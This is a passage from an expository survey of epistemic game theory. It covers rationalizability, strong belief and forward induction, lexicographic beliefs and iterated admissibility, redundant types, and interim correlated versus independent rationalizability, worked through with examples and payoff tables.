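Under axioms of determinacy, one of the players has a winning strategy in certain infinite games of perfect information. Zoble connects these axioms to rationalizability through a game of justification. A defender justifies a strategy by naming a belief that makes it a best reply, along with a set of the opponent's strategies to which this belief gives probability one. A challenger picks any strategy from that set, and the defender must then justify that one. In standard set theory, the original strategy is rationalizable if and only if the defender can keep answering forever. For common belief in rationality, her answers must also fit together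 into probability distributions, and a measurable winning strategy ensures this.

Zoble constructs a game in which they are incompatible. The construction uses the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 2. Choosing 0 is a best reply only to the belief that the other player's choice is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Choosing any x greater than 0 and up to 1 is a best reply only to certainty that the other player will choose φ(x), where φ is a function with values between 0 and 1. All choices from 0 to 1 are therefore rationalizable.

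If a player chooses 0 and is certain that the other player is rational, she must think that his choice x is uniformly distributed and that he expects φ(x). Her second-order belief must then give probability one to the pairs (x, φ(x)). But Zoble makes φ so irregular that these pairs have probability zero under every distribution that gives no single pair a positive probability. She can meet either requirement alone, but no joint belief meets both. Choosing 0 is therefore inconsistent with being certain that the other player is rational, even though it is rationalizable.

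If the theorem held for all bounded payoffs, every set of real numbers would be Lebesgue measurable (have a well-defined length), which contradicts the axiom of choice. Without that axiom, the general theorem is consistent if and only if the existence of an inaccessible cardinal is consistent. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. This should not be a problem for economists who use ordinary payoffs. But it shows that the theorem does not follow from the universal type space containing every hierarchy, because the hierarchy required for a strategy may not exist.

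### Correlated equilibrium in infinite games

The same problem affects correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each player. *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (Zoble, 2026) compares two definitions that agree in finite games. Deviation stability requires that no player can raise her expected payoff by using a measurable rule to replace her recommendations. Conditional rationality requires that, with probability one, each player's recommended strategy is a best reply to the distribution of the other's strategy conditional on that recommendation.

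Conditional rationality always implies deviation stability, and Zoble proves that the two are equivalent when payoffs are Borel measurable. For analytically measurable payoffs, a somewhat larger class, the standard axioms do not settle whether the two are equivalent.

Zoble assumes Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which allows only sets that can be built up in stages by explicit definition. Under this axiom, he gives an example of a distribution that is deviation stable even though the strategies recommended to player 1 are not best replies to any belief. Each of these strategies has a better alternative, but any measurable rule for choosing alternatives picks a better one with probability zero. Under Martin's axiom and the failure of the continuum hypothesis, no such example exists for these payoffs.

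Zoble proves that conditionally rational distributions, by contrast, give probability one to strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality, and he takes this as a reason to define correlated equilibrium by conditional rationality. In the proof, he first discards a set of recommendations with probability zero, so that all the rest are best replies. He then turns each remaining recommendation into a type in the universal type space, starting from the belief it gives the player about the other player's recommendation.

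The universal type space is convenient here, but one could also use the remaining recommendations as the types. Each already comes with a belief about the other player's recommendation, which is both the other player's strategy and his type, so the distribution supplies every type the argument needs.

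## Forward induction and weak dominance

When players move only once, a small type space can leave out rationalizable strategies but cannot add strategies that are not rationalizable. In games with several moves, it can also allow outcomes that the universal type space excludes. Players may see something unexpected, and what they conclude from it depends on which explanations the type space contains.

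### A surprising move

In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, Bob first decides whether to stay at home or go out. If he stays at home, he and Ann each get 2. If he goes out, Ann learns this, and each then chooses the opera or the film without knowing the other's choice. Bob prefers the opera and Ann prefers the film, but they get nothing unless they meet. In the table, Bob chooses the row and his payoff comes first.

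| | Ann: opera | Ann: film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob stays at home | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bob goes to the opera | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bob goes to the film | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Bob stays at home because Ann would choose the film if he went out. Forward induction is an argument against this equilibrium. Bob can get 2 by staying at home and at most 1 by going to the film, so if he is rational and goes out, he must be going to the opera. Ann should therefore choose the opera too. Bob can foresee this, so he should go to the opera and get 3. More generally, a player who reasons by forward induction treats a surprising move as the deliberate choice of a rational opponent whenever she can.

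Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) point out in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* that common belief in rationality at the start of the game does not rule out the first equilibrium. Bob is certain that Ann would choose the film, so staying at home is rational for him. Ann is certain that he will stay at home, and if he went out, she would think he was irrational and going to the film. Her plan to choose the film is a best reply to that belief. To exclude the equilibrium, we need an assumption about what Ann would believe if Bob surprised her by going out.

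### Beliefs at every point in the game

An ordinary type has a single probability distribution. If Ann's distribution gives probability zero to Bob going out, it does not determine what she would believe if he did, because conditioning on that event would mean dividing by zero. A conditional probability system solves this problem by giving her a separate distribution for each thing she might observe. If μ(A | B) is the probability she assigns to A after observing B, the system must satisfy two conditions:

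- μ(B | B) = 1, so she is certain of what she has observed.
- If A is part of B and B is part of C, then μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) × μ(B | C).

The second condition is the usual rule for updating probabilities. Suppose Ann initially gives probability 0.9 to Bob staying at home, 0.06 to him going to the opera and 0.04 to him going to the film. If he goes out, she must give the opera probability 0.6. But if she was initially certain that he would stay at home, both sides of the equation are zero, so she can adopt any new belief about where he is going.

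In a game with several moves, each type has a conditional probability system over the other player's strategies and types. A strategy is rational for a type if it is optimal given the type's beliefs at the start and every later point that the strategy allows the game to reach.

In 1999, Battigalli and Siniscalchi constructed a universal type space for these beliefs, using a construction similar to those for ordinary beliefs. Each order of belief is a conditional probability system instead of a single distribution, and the coherent hierarchies form a complete type space. Each hierarchy specifies what Ann would think if Bob surprised her, what Bob expects her to think in that case, and so on.

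### Strong belief

Ann strongly believes an event if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as it is consistent with what she has observed. Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare such an event to a working hypothesis. In the example, Bob could rationally go out if he expected Ann to choose the opera. So if she strongly believes that he is rational, she must be certain, when he goes out, that he is going to the opera.

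We can now repeat the previous section's definitions with strong belief in place of certainty. R₁ still contains the rational strategy–type pairs, and Rₘ₊₁ contains those in Rₘ whose type strongly believes that the other player's pair is in Rₘ. Pairs that belong to all these sets satisfy rationality and common strong belief in rationality. With a complete type space, the example works out as follows:

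- R₁ excludes Bob going to the film, because he would do better at home.
- R₂ excludes Ann choosing the film, because she must expect Bob at the opera if he goes out.
- R₃ excludes Bob staying at home, because he is certain that Ann will choose the opera.

Extensive-form rationalizability, which David Pearce proposed in 1984, is a similar elimination process that does not use types. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal under some conditional probability system that gives probability one to the other player's surviving strategies at every point those strategies can reach. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in any complete type space, the strategies in Rₘ are exactly those surviving m rounds, and the strategies in every Rₘ are exactly the extensive-form rationalizable ones. *An Epistemic Characterisation of Extensive Form Rationalisability* (Siniscalchi and Battigalli, 1999) had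 already shown the second result with a universal type space. The 2002 definition of a type space requires compact type sets and continuous beliefs, so Friedenberg and Keisler's counterexample does not apply.

When surprised, a player who satisfies all these conditions gives up only the beliefs she has to. In an example game, Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue, starting with Ann.

| The game ends when | Ann gets | Bob gets |
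| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Backward induction starts from the last move, where Bob would stop to get 3 instead of 0. Ann would therefore stop at move 3, Bob at move 2, and Ann at move 1. But suppose Ann continues at move 1. If she planned to stop at move 3, she could get at most 2, less than the 3 she turned down. So if she is rational, she must plan to continue again, hoping that Bob will irrationally let the game run to the end. Bob can no longer believe both that Ann is rational and that she strongly believes he is rational, so he keeps only the first belief. He then plans to continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, and Ann stops at move 1 because she foresees this.

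The outcome is the same as with backward induction, but Bob's plan is different. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that the two methods always give the same outcome in finite games where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves, know the payoffs and are never indifferent between two endings. They describe the underlying assumptions about how players revise their beliefs as "rather strong" and do not claim that extensive-form rationalizability is the right version of forward induction.

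### Why adding types can remove outcomes

Anyone who is certain of an event is also certain of everything it implies. This property, called monotonicity, fails for strong belief. To see why, consider two events in the opera example:

- E: Bob is rational and is certain that Ann will choose the film.
- F: Bob is rational.

E implies F, but Ann can strongly believe E without strongly believing F. Suppose she is initially certain of E, and therefore that Bob will stay at home. If he goes out, E must be false, so strong belief in E no longer restricts what she thinks. She may decide that he is irrational and going to the film. But F could still be true, because going out is rational for Bob if he expects her to choose the opera. To strongly believe F, she would have to remain certain that he is rational.

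In a small type space, E and F can be the same event. Suppose Bob has only one type, b, and Ann has only one type, a. As type b, Bob is certain that Ann will choose the film. As type a, Ann is certain that Bob will stay at home, but if he went out, she would be certain that he was going to the film. Staying at home is the only rational strategy for b, so in this type space Bob is irrational if he goes out. Ann can therefore think he is irrational if he goes out and still count as strongly believing in his rationality. The pairs "b stays at home" and "a chooses the film" therefore belong to every Rₘ.

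We now add a type b′ of Bob and a type a′ of Ann who are each certain that the other is of the new type and will choose the opera. Type b′ rationally goes out. Type a has the same belief hierarchy as before, but she no longer strongly believes that Bob is rational, because if he went out she would stop believing in his rationality even though b′ is a rational type that does so. She is eliminated at R₂, and b, who is certain that he faces her, is eliminated at R₃. Only the two new types remain, and both choose the opera. Adding types has therefore replaced one prediction with another, whereas with ordinary belief in rationality it could only have added strategies to the prediction.

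Type a can stop strongly believing in Bob's rationality even though her beliefs stay the same. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain that this happens because the event has changed. In the small type space, the event we have been calling "Bob is rational" is really "Bob is rational and has b's belief hierarchy". This imprecision matters for strong belief but is harmless for ordinary belief, since anyone who is certain of the longer statement is also certain of the shorter one.

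### What smaller type spaces predict

A small type space may also be a deliberate description of the players' circumstances. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) imagine a society with a "lady's choice" convention: everyone expects Ann to choose her favourite, and everyone knows this. They represent the convention by a type space in which all of Bob's types are certain that Ann will choose the film, with no other restrictions. If Bob is rational, he then stays at home. If he goes out, Ann cannot explain this as a rational choice, so she may expect him at either place. Both of her strategies therefore survive, even though the convention makes Bob certain that she will choose the film.

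Battigalli and Friedenberg also describe what every possible type space can predict. They define an extensive-form best response set as a set of strategies for each player, in which each strategy is optimal under some conditional probability system with two properties:

- It strongly believes that the other player will use a strategy from his or her set.
- Every other strategy that is optimal under it also belongs to the player's set.

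Rationality and common strong belief in rationality produce such a set in every type space. Conversely, for every non-empty set of this kind, they produce exactly that set in some type space. The opera example has three such sets.

| Bob | Ann | A type space that gives this prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at home | Opera or film | The lady's choice convention |
| Stays at home | Film | Types a and b only |
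| Opera | Opera | Any complete type space |

The set can also be empty. If all of Ann's types are initially certain that Bob will go to the film, none of them believes he is rational, and no strategy satisfies all the conditions.

Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that the right prediction depends on what the analyst assumes. If she assumes only rationality and common strong belief in it, she should use the extensive-form rationalizable strategies. If she also knows something about the players' beliefs, she should use the best response set that fits what she knows. If she wants to allow for any restriction the players might commonly accept, she must take the union of all the best response sets, which in the example rules out only Bob's going to the film. In games where players move once and simultaneously, the first and third approaches give the same answer.

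Small type spaces can bring back many of the equilibria that forward induction was meant to exclude. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Dekel and Siniscalchi report that, in two-player games where both players see all earlier moves, every pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium is part of some extensive-form best response set.

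In some games, however, the type space makes no difference to the outcome. Battigalli and Friedenberg give the example of a three-move Centipede game, in which Ann and Bob take turns choosing to stop or continue, and Ann moves first and last. Suppose a best response set included a strategy in which she continues at her first move. She would have to plan to stop at her last move, because continuing there is irrational. Bob would expect this and stop before her, so she would have done better to stop at once. Therefore, in every type space that yields a prediction, Ann stops at her first move.

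Each restriction Δ on first-order beliefs yields a set of Δ-rationalizable strategies, and these sets are exactly the best response sets. But an analyst cannot always find the right Δ by listing the first-order beliefs in a type space, because the type space may also restrict higher-order beliefs. In one of Battigalli and Friedenberg's examples, a Δ chosen this way predicts no strategies in common with the correct prediction. Battigalli and Friedenberg also correct the definition of Δ-rationalizability for games with several moves. Players must strongly believe the results of all earlier rounds of elimination, not only the latest, because strong belief in a smaller set does not imply strong belief in a larger one.

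### Checking that a type space is rich enough

The type space with a, a′, b and b′ gives the same prediction as a complete one, so forward induction does not require a universal type space. But we chose those types because we already knew the answer. An analyst who leaves out a type by accident may get an entirely wrong prediction, so she needs a way to check the type space before she uses it.

De Vito shows that Friedenberg's conditions for a complete type space to contain every finite order of belief, or every hierarchy, are also sufficient for conditional beliefs. He needed a new proof because Friedenberg's method extends one probability distribution at a time. An updating rule connects the distributions in a conditional probability system, and extending each one separately may violate that rule.

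De Vito also allows players to observe more kinds of events. The 1999 construction requires every observable event to be both open and closed, as it always is in a finite game. But suppose a firm learns that its rival's price is below 10. A sequence of beliefs concentrated on prices closer and closer to 10 can converge to certainty that the price is exactly 10, which contradicts what the firm has learned. The set of conditional probability systems is then not closed, so the usual compactness arguments can fail.

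Guarino removes topology altogether. Battigalli and Siniscalchi had conjectured that Heifetz and Samet's method of collecting hierarchies from type spaces would work for conditional beliefs, and he proves that it does. To show that the resulting type space is also complete, he builds it again from sentences about conditional probabilities, some of them infinitely long. This part of the proof requires that players can observe only countably many events.

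### Weak dominance

Iterated admissibility also selects the opera in Ann and Bob's game, although it ignores the order of moves. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, never does worse and sometimes does better, and admissible otherwise. Iterated admissibility removes all the weakly dominated strategies, then those weakly dominated in what remains, and so on. In the table, Bob always does worse by going to the film than by staying at home, so that strategy is removed first. The film is then weakly dominated for Ann, because she does equally well with the opera if Bob stays at home and better with it if he goes to the opera. Once the film is removed for Ann, Bob prefers the opera to staying at home.

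This procedure is harder to justify in terms of the players' beliefs. A strategy is admissible if and only if it is a best reply to a belief that gives every strategy of the other player positive probability. So Ann seems to have to rule nothing out in order to choose admissibly, but if she is certain that Bob is rational, she must rule out his going to the film. Larry Samuelson pointed out this conflict in 1992.

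Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, resolve it with lexicographic probability systems. Such a system is a finite list of probability distributions, or hypotheses, in order of importance. A player compares strategies by their expected payoffs under her first hypothesis and uses each later one only to break remaining ties. Suppose Ann's hypotheses are, in order, that Bob stays at home, goes to the opera, and goes to the film. Her two strategies tie under the first hypothesis and the opera is better under the second, so she chooses the opera. She has not ruled out that Bob goes to the film, but she considers it infinitely less likely than the other two.

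Ann *assumes* an event if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. A player is rational if her strategy is optimal under her list and she is cautious, meaning that the list as a whole rules out nothing about the other player's strategy and type. We define the sets R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on as before, with assumption in place of strong belief.

Assumption is not monotone either, so predictions again depend on the type space. If Bob's only type expects Ann to choose the film, his only rational choice is to stay at home. Ann may then put "Bob goes to the film" second on her list and "Bob goes to the opera" third, and still assume that he is rational. She then chooses the film. If we add a type of Bob that expects her to choose the opera, she must put "Bob goes to the opera" before "Bob goes to the film" to assume that he is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues show that the possible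 predictions across all type spaces are what they call self-admissible sets, which are similar to Battigalli and Friedenberg's best response sets. *Self-admissible sets* (Brandenburger and Friedenberg, 2010) studies them in Centipede, the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and other games.

In a complete type space, the strategies in Rₘ are exactly those that survive m rounds of removing weakly dominated strategies. Complete here means that the space contains every cautious belief and at least one incautious type. The following game, in which Ann chooses the row and her payoff is listed first, shows why incautious types are necessary.

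| | C | R | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| M | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

Only L is ever removed, so D survives every round. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational, her first hypotheses exclude L. D is then a best reply only if C and R are equally likely, in which case U and M are just as good. Since she rules nothing out, some later hypothesis must include L. For D to remain optimal, this hypothesis must also include R, because otherwise U would be better. But Bob is irrational in this hypothesis, and R always gives him the highest payoff he can get. He can choose R and be irrational only if he is incautious, so the type space must include incautious types of Bob.

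### Running out of hypotheses

Brandenburger and colleagues' result covers any finite number of rounds, but they prove that infinitely many rounds of assumption are impossible in a complete type space where beliefs vary continuously with types. In such a space, no pair belongs to all the sets Rₘ unless Ann's choice makes no difference to her payoff.

The reason is that Ann's list of hypotheses is finite. To satisfy every condition, she must consider Bob's pairs outside R₁ infinitely less likely than those inside it, the pairs in R₁ but outside R₂ infinitely less likely than those in R₂, and so on. Bob has many types that meet one condition but not the next, so the sets keep shrinking and each step requires another hypothesis. In a small type space, the sets can stop shrinking after a few steps, and then a short list is enough.

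Strong belief avoids this problem because Ann revises her beliefs only when she observes a move, and a finite game has only finitely many moves. She does not have to rank all of Bob's types by likelihood.

Later authors found several ways round the impossibility. In *Common assumption of rationality*, Lee and Keisler construct complete type spaces in which the infinite assumption can hold, and show that it then implies iterated admissibility. Beliefs in these type spaces do not vary continuously with types, but each space differs only in its topology from some complete type space in which they do. The topology determines which sets of strategy–type pairs are open, and a cautious player must give some weight to every open set. Whether players can satisfy the infinite assumption therefore depends on a technical choice that has no obvious meaning for them.

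Other authors change the definition of caution or of belief. De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, studies cautious belief, a concept he introduced earlier with Emiliano Catonini. A player cautiously believes an event if her first few hypotheses each assign it probability one and together give positive probability to every strategy consistent with it. She has to be cautious about the other player's strategies, but not about his types. De Vito proves that type spaces with the same belief hierarchies always give the same predictions under this concept, so a modeller's choice of topology no longer affects the predictions.

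In *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, Barelli and Galanis (2012) give players ordinary beliefs instead of lexicographic ones. The players use separate tie-breaking sets to choose between strategies that lead to the same outcomes given what they expect. Common belief in rationality can then hold in complete, compact and continuous type spaces, and it leads to iterated admissibility.

### A belief that no complete model can contain

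The impossibility above depends on how we define caution. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler describe a more basic obstacle, which does not involve probabilities or payoffs. They use "assumption" differently, to mean a player's strongest belief, which implies all her others. Suppose that "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Does she believe that Bob's assumption is wrong? If she does, then the assumption she attributes to Bob is true, so she should consider it right. If she does not, then that assumption is false, so she should consider it wrong. Both answers lead to a contradiction, so no model can contain this combination of beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler use this argument to prove that if players can form any statement of first-order logic about each other's beliefs, then in every model some statement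 is true of one player in some state but is never assumed by the other.

The complete type spaces in this section do not contradict the theorem, because they limit what players can have beliefs about. Brandenburger and Keisler note that the topological conditions in the work on strong belief and weak dominance effectively restrict the players' language. They also construct complete models for a language that includes "and", "or", "every", "some", belief and assumption, but omits negation. A complete type space therefore contains every belief expressible in its own framework, but not every belief an analyst could describe.

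### Is a complete type space neutral?

Battigalli and Siniscalchi recommend a complete type space as the simplest way to avoid biasing the analysis with restrictions the analyst may not have noticed. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain that an analyst can still add a restriction openly by keeping the universal type space and defining an event that expresses the restriction, such as all of Bob's types expecting Ann to choose the film. The analyst then assumes that the players are rational, that they satisfy the restriction, and that they have a common strong belief in both together. These assumptions give the lady's choice prediction without removing any types.

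Brandenburger and colleagues see a small type space as a description of the context, which reflects the players' experiences before the game. They see a complete type space as the special case in which the game has no context. This suggests that an analyst who uses a complete type space is also making an assumption about the players, which may be false if they share a convention.

The case for this second view is strongest when Bob breaks the convention by going out. Ann can then no longer believe both that he is rational and that he expects her to choose the film. With common strong belief in rationality in the complete type space, she continues to believe that he is rational and gives up the other belief, whereas in the lady's choice type space she does the opposite. There is no logical reason to prefer either response, and real people might react either way.

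A complete type space therefore leaves open which beliefs players hold, but assuming common strong belief in rationality within it favours rational explanations of surprising moves. Each additional type of Bob may rationally explain another surprising move, and Ann must then accept such an explanation whenever he makes that move. This is a good reason to state the assumptions in the universal type space, where an analyst can compare both responses, but it does not establish which one to expect from Ann.

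## Which differences between types change behaviour

The universal type space T treats two types as the same if and only if their belief hierarchies agree. Theorists have found types with the same hierarchy that can behave differently, so T can merge types that an analyst needs to distinguish to predict play. They have also found types with different hierarchies that behave alike in a given game, so T can separate types that an analyst of that game doesn't need to distinguish.

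### Two coins that reveal the state together

Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, describe a game with two equally likely states, +1 and −1. Each of two players chooses a, b or c. A player who chooses c always gets 0. A player who chooses a or b gets 1 if both players choose the same letter in state +1, or if one chooses a and the other b in state −1. Otherwise she loses 10.

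They compare two type spaces for this game. In the larger one, we can picture each player tossing a fair coin and seeing only her own result. The state is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Each player therefore has two types, heads and tails. Seeing her own coin gives her no information about the state, so both types assign each state probability one half, are certain that the other player does too, and so on. The smaller type space has no coins, and each player has a single type who considers the states equally likely. All these types have the same belief hierarchy, so they correspond to the same point of T.

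With the coins, the players can coordinate perfectly by choosing a after heads and b after tails. They then choose the same letter when the coins match (state +1) and different letters when the coins differ (state −1). This rule is an equilibrium, and so is the same rule with a and b swapped. Both players always choosing c is also an equilibrium, so all three actions are rationalizable for every type.

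Without the coins, player 1 cannot link player 2's choice to the state. Even if she is sure that he will not choose c, a succeeds only half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. The same is true of b, so c is the only rationalizable action.

Game theorists already knew that redundant types can work as private signals that help players coordinate, which turns Nash equilibria into correlated ones. Such signals would not help here, because both players choosing c is also the only correlated equilibrium in the smaller type space. The coins help because together they reveal the state, although neither does alone.

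This is a problem for the idea that an analyst loses nothing by assuming that the players commonly know the universal type space. Ely and Pęski accept that the assumption is harmless for describing beliefs, but not for predicting behaviour. In their game, it implies that players who commonly believe the states are equally likely must choose c. They also give a game in which one action is not rationalizable for any type in T, although players use it in an equilibrium of a very simple type space.

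### Beliefs about what the other player's type would reveal

Ely and Pęski reject repairing the hierarchies by adding beliefs about the other player's type label, for two reasons. A label has no meaning outside the type space that uses it, so types from different spaces could not be compared. The repair would also separate the heads type from the tails type, even though they have the same rationalizable actions in every game.

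They ask instead what a player would believe about the state if she learned the other player's type. Beforehand, she has a probability distribution over the possible answers. With the coins, she assigns probability one half to becoming certain of state +1 and one half to becoming certain of state −1. Without them, she is sure that she would still consider the states equally likely.

In the two-signal example, a player of type h who learned that the other player was also type h would raise her probability for state 1 from 0.8 to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If she learned that the other player was type ℓ, she would lower it to 0.5. Her first-order belief of the new kind therefore assigns probability 0.68 to the conditional belief 0.94 and 0.32 to the conditional belief 0.5. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over her own conditional belief and the other player's first-order belief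 of this kind. Higher orders are defined in the usual way.

To collect all these hierarchies in one space, Ely and Pęski replace Θ with Δ(Θ), the set of distributions over states, and repeat the standard construction. They call the resulting hierarchies Δ-hierarchies; this Δ is unrelated to the restrictions Δ from earlier sections. For two-player games, they prove that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if they have the same Δ-hierarchy. Every Δ-hierarchy belongs to a type in some ordinary type space.

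The proof that different Δ-hierarchies lead to different behaviour in some game treats each type as a rule that lists its rationalizable actions in every possible game. It shows that these rules form a type space over Δ(Θ), which is the universal one apart from relabelling. Two different Δ-hierarchies therefore correspond to two different rules, which must list different actions in at least one game.

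The result also shows that the choice of maps in the definition of universality matters. The map that sends heads and tails to the single type of the smaller space preserves beliefs, since each type still considers the states equally likely. But it does not preserve what a player would believe after learning the other's type, and the rationalizable actions differ between the two spaces.

Dekel and Siniscalchi find this result "intriguing and surprising" but do not understand how an observer could elicit a Δ-hierarchy. Its first level is a player's belief about her own beliefs, which is hard to elicit with bets. That level also describes how she would react to learning the other player's type, which depends on the type space the analyst has chosen. In their view, types that share a hierarchy are indistinguishable, so a solution concept should treat them alike. They make an exception for types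 that represent hard information, such as the result of a study that a bidder has read.

The objection is convincing if types are only notation for hierarchies, because a player can then learn nothing from the other player's type except his hierarchy. It is weaker if the coins exist, because an observer could then offer player 1 a bet on the state that is cancelled unless player 2's coin shows heads. Her choice would reveal her belief about the state conditional on heads. But the observer has to mention the coin to offer this bet, which suggests that the description of the situation should have included the coin from the start.

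### What redundant types stand for

Liu (2009) proves a general version of this suggestion in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*. Under a mild condition, any type space with redundant types is equivalent to one without them over a larger set of states of nature. The two spaces have the same belief hierarchies if we ignore the facts added to the states of nature.

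In Ely and Pęski's example, it is enough to add player 1's coin to the state. The first-order beliefs are then as follows.

| | State +1, coin 1 heads | State +1, coin 1 tails | State −1, coin 1 heads | State −1, coin 1 tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1, heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player 1, tails | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Player 2, heads | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Player 2, tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

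All four rows are different, so no types are redundant any more. Adding up the columns for each original state still gives one half in every row.

Liu concludes that redundant types can change equilibrium predictions only because the players are unsure of something the analyst left out. An analyst should therefore use a type space without redundant types, unless she thinks she has misdescribed what the players are unsure of. Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, shows that every model of the kind he considers splits in exactly one way into a model without redundant types and a correlating device from which, by itself, no individual player learns anything. In the example, these are the smaller type space and the pair of coins.

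On this view, information was lost in Ely and Pęski's example because the analyst chose too small a set Θ, not because she used a universal type space. The universal type space over the larger set contains all four types as separate points. However, she can enlarge Θ this way only if she knows what to add. If she suspects that the players saw some signal but doesn't know which, she needs either Δ-hierarchies or a solution concept that allows for such signals without listing them.

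### Interim correlated rationalizability

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, take the second approach. They keep ordinary belief hierarchies but let a player think that the other's action is correlated with the state, even after taking his type into account. Interim correlated rationalizability (ICR) starts with all of a type's actions and removes some in each round. With two players, an action a₁ of type t₁ survives round k + 1 if there is a probability distribution ν over states, types and actions (θ, t₂, a₂) such that

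- ν gives positive probability only to combinations in which a₂ has survived k rounds for type t₂;
- a₁ maximises player 1's expected payoff under ν;
- summing ν over a₂ gives β₁(t₁), so that ν agrees with what t₁ already believes about the state and the other player's type.

A type's ICR actions are those that survive every round. Ely and Pęski's version of rationalizability, which Dekel and colleagues call interim independent rationalizability (IIR), also requires that player 1's belief about a₂ depend only on t₂, not also on θ.

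In the earlier investment game, the first round removes investing for type ℓ but not for type h. In the second round, only an opponent of type h might still invest. Type h gives "state 1, other is h" a probability of 0.64, which is above the required 0.6, so she keeps both actions in every later round. If the signals were right only 75 percent of the time, the probability would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the second round would remove investing for her too.

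In Ely and Pęski's game, the same actions survive ICR with and without the coins. Under ICR, the single type in the smaller space can believe that the other player will choose a in state +1 and b in state −1. Action a is a best reply to this belief, so it survives, as do b and c.

### Why ICR depends only on belief hierarchies

Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same belief hierarchy always have the same ICR actions, even if they come from different type spaces. The proof goes round by round. In the first round, a player may believe anything about the other's action in each state, so only her first-order belief matters. In the second, her surviving actions depend on her joint belief about the state and which actions the other player has left. His first-order belief determines which actions he has left, so her second-order belief is enough. In general, beliefs up to order k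 determine which actions survive k rounds.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) show the converse in a companion paper, *Topologies on types*. If two types have different hierarchies, they have different ICR actions in some finite game. They use games in which players report their beliefs and get higher expected payoffs for more accurate reports. Suppose a player reports a probability r for state 1 and gets 1 − (r − θ)², where the state θ is 0 or 1. If she assigns state 1 probability p, reporting r instead of p lowers her expected payoff by (r − p)², so she chooses the allowed report closest to p.

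Each player reports her first-order belief and her second-order belief. Her payoff for the second report depends on the true state and the other player's first report. After the first round of elimination, only nearly truthful first reports remain, so her best second report is close to her true second-order belief. The same argument applies to each higher order the game includes. If two hierarchies differ at order k, a game with k reports and a fine enough grid of allowed answers separates them.

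Together, the two results show that two types have the same ICR actions in every game exactly when their belief hierarchies agree. Dekel and colleagues conclude that Mertens and Zamir's universal type space is the "right" one for ICR. Ely and Pęski's is the right one for IIR in two-player games. The best type space to use therefore depends on how the analyst thinks players form beliefs about each other's actions.

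### Is the extra correlation reasonable?

ICR can permit odd behaviour. In an example by Dekel and colleagues, two players decide whether to bet on one of two equally likely states, with no information about which is true. Betting costs 1. If both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. Player 1 might think that player 2 will bet only in the state where player 1 wins. She then expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from betting. Player 2 might think the same in reverse, so both may bet, even though they then lose 2 between them.

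Under IIR, neither player bets. If player 2's choice is independent of the state, player 1's winnings and losses against him cancel out on average, leaving her with the cost of 1.

Dekel and colleagues defend the correlation by treating nature as another player. Aumann argued in 1987 that, in a three-player game, what player 3 expects player 1 to do may depend on what he expects player 2 to do, even if players 1 and 2 act independently. Similarly, if player 1 doesn't know what makes player 2 choose one rationalizable action over another, it is not obvious why her uncertainty about this should be independent of her uncertainty about the state.

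They also point out that a ban on correlation with the state is fragile if players can still expect correlation among their opponents. If we add a third player who knows the state but whose actions affect nobody's payoff, player 1 can think that player 2's bet is correlated with the third player's action, which is correlated with the state. Betting then becomes rationalizable again. The analyst would have to list everyone whom some player might think well informed, even people with no part in the game.

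This is a good argument for using ICR when the model may be incomplete, since ICR actions are exactly those consistent with common belief in rationality and in the type space. IIR also requires common belief in independence. If the analyst is confident that she has described all the players' information, the second betting story is hard to believe, and she has a reason to assume independence. The choice between ICR and IIR makes no difference in some important classes of games, including games where a player gains more from raising her action when others raise theirs, and two-player games where each player knows her own value and cares about nothing else that is uncertain.

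### The smallest description for one game

The converse theorem establishes only that, for any two distinct hierarchies, some game separates them. Most games separate very few pairs. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) therefore fix one finite game and keep only the differences between types that affect which actions survive some round of ICR.

An ordinary type space assigns one belief to each type. Gossner and Veiel instead use a set of reduced types for each player and a rule that assigns a reduced type to every possible belief about the state and the other players' reduced types. Several beliefs can have the same reduced type. They also require that the types in any ordinary type space can be assigned reduced types consistently with this rule.

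Giving everyone the same reduced type would meet these requirements but would not help to predict play. Gossner and Veiel therefore also require a player's reduced type to determine which of her actions survive each round. They call a description that meets all the requirements a strategic quotient. The universal type space is one, because a hierarchy determines the ICR actions at every round, but it is far larger than necessary.

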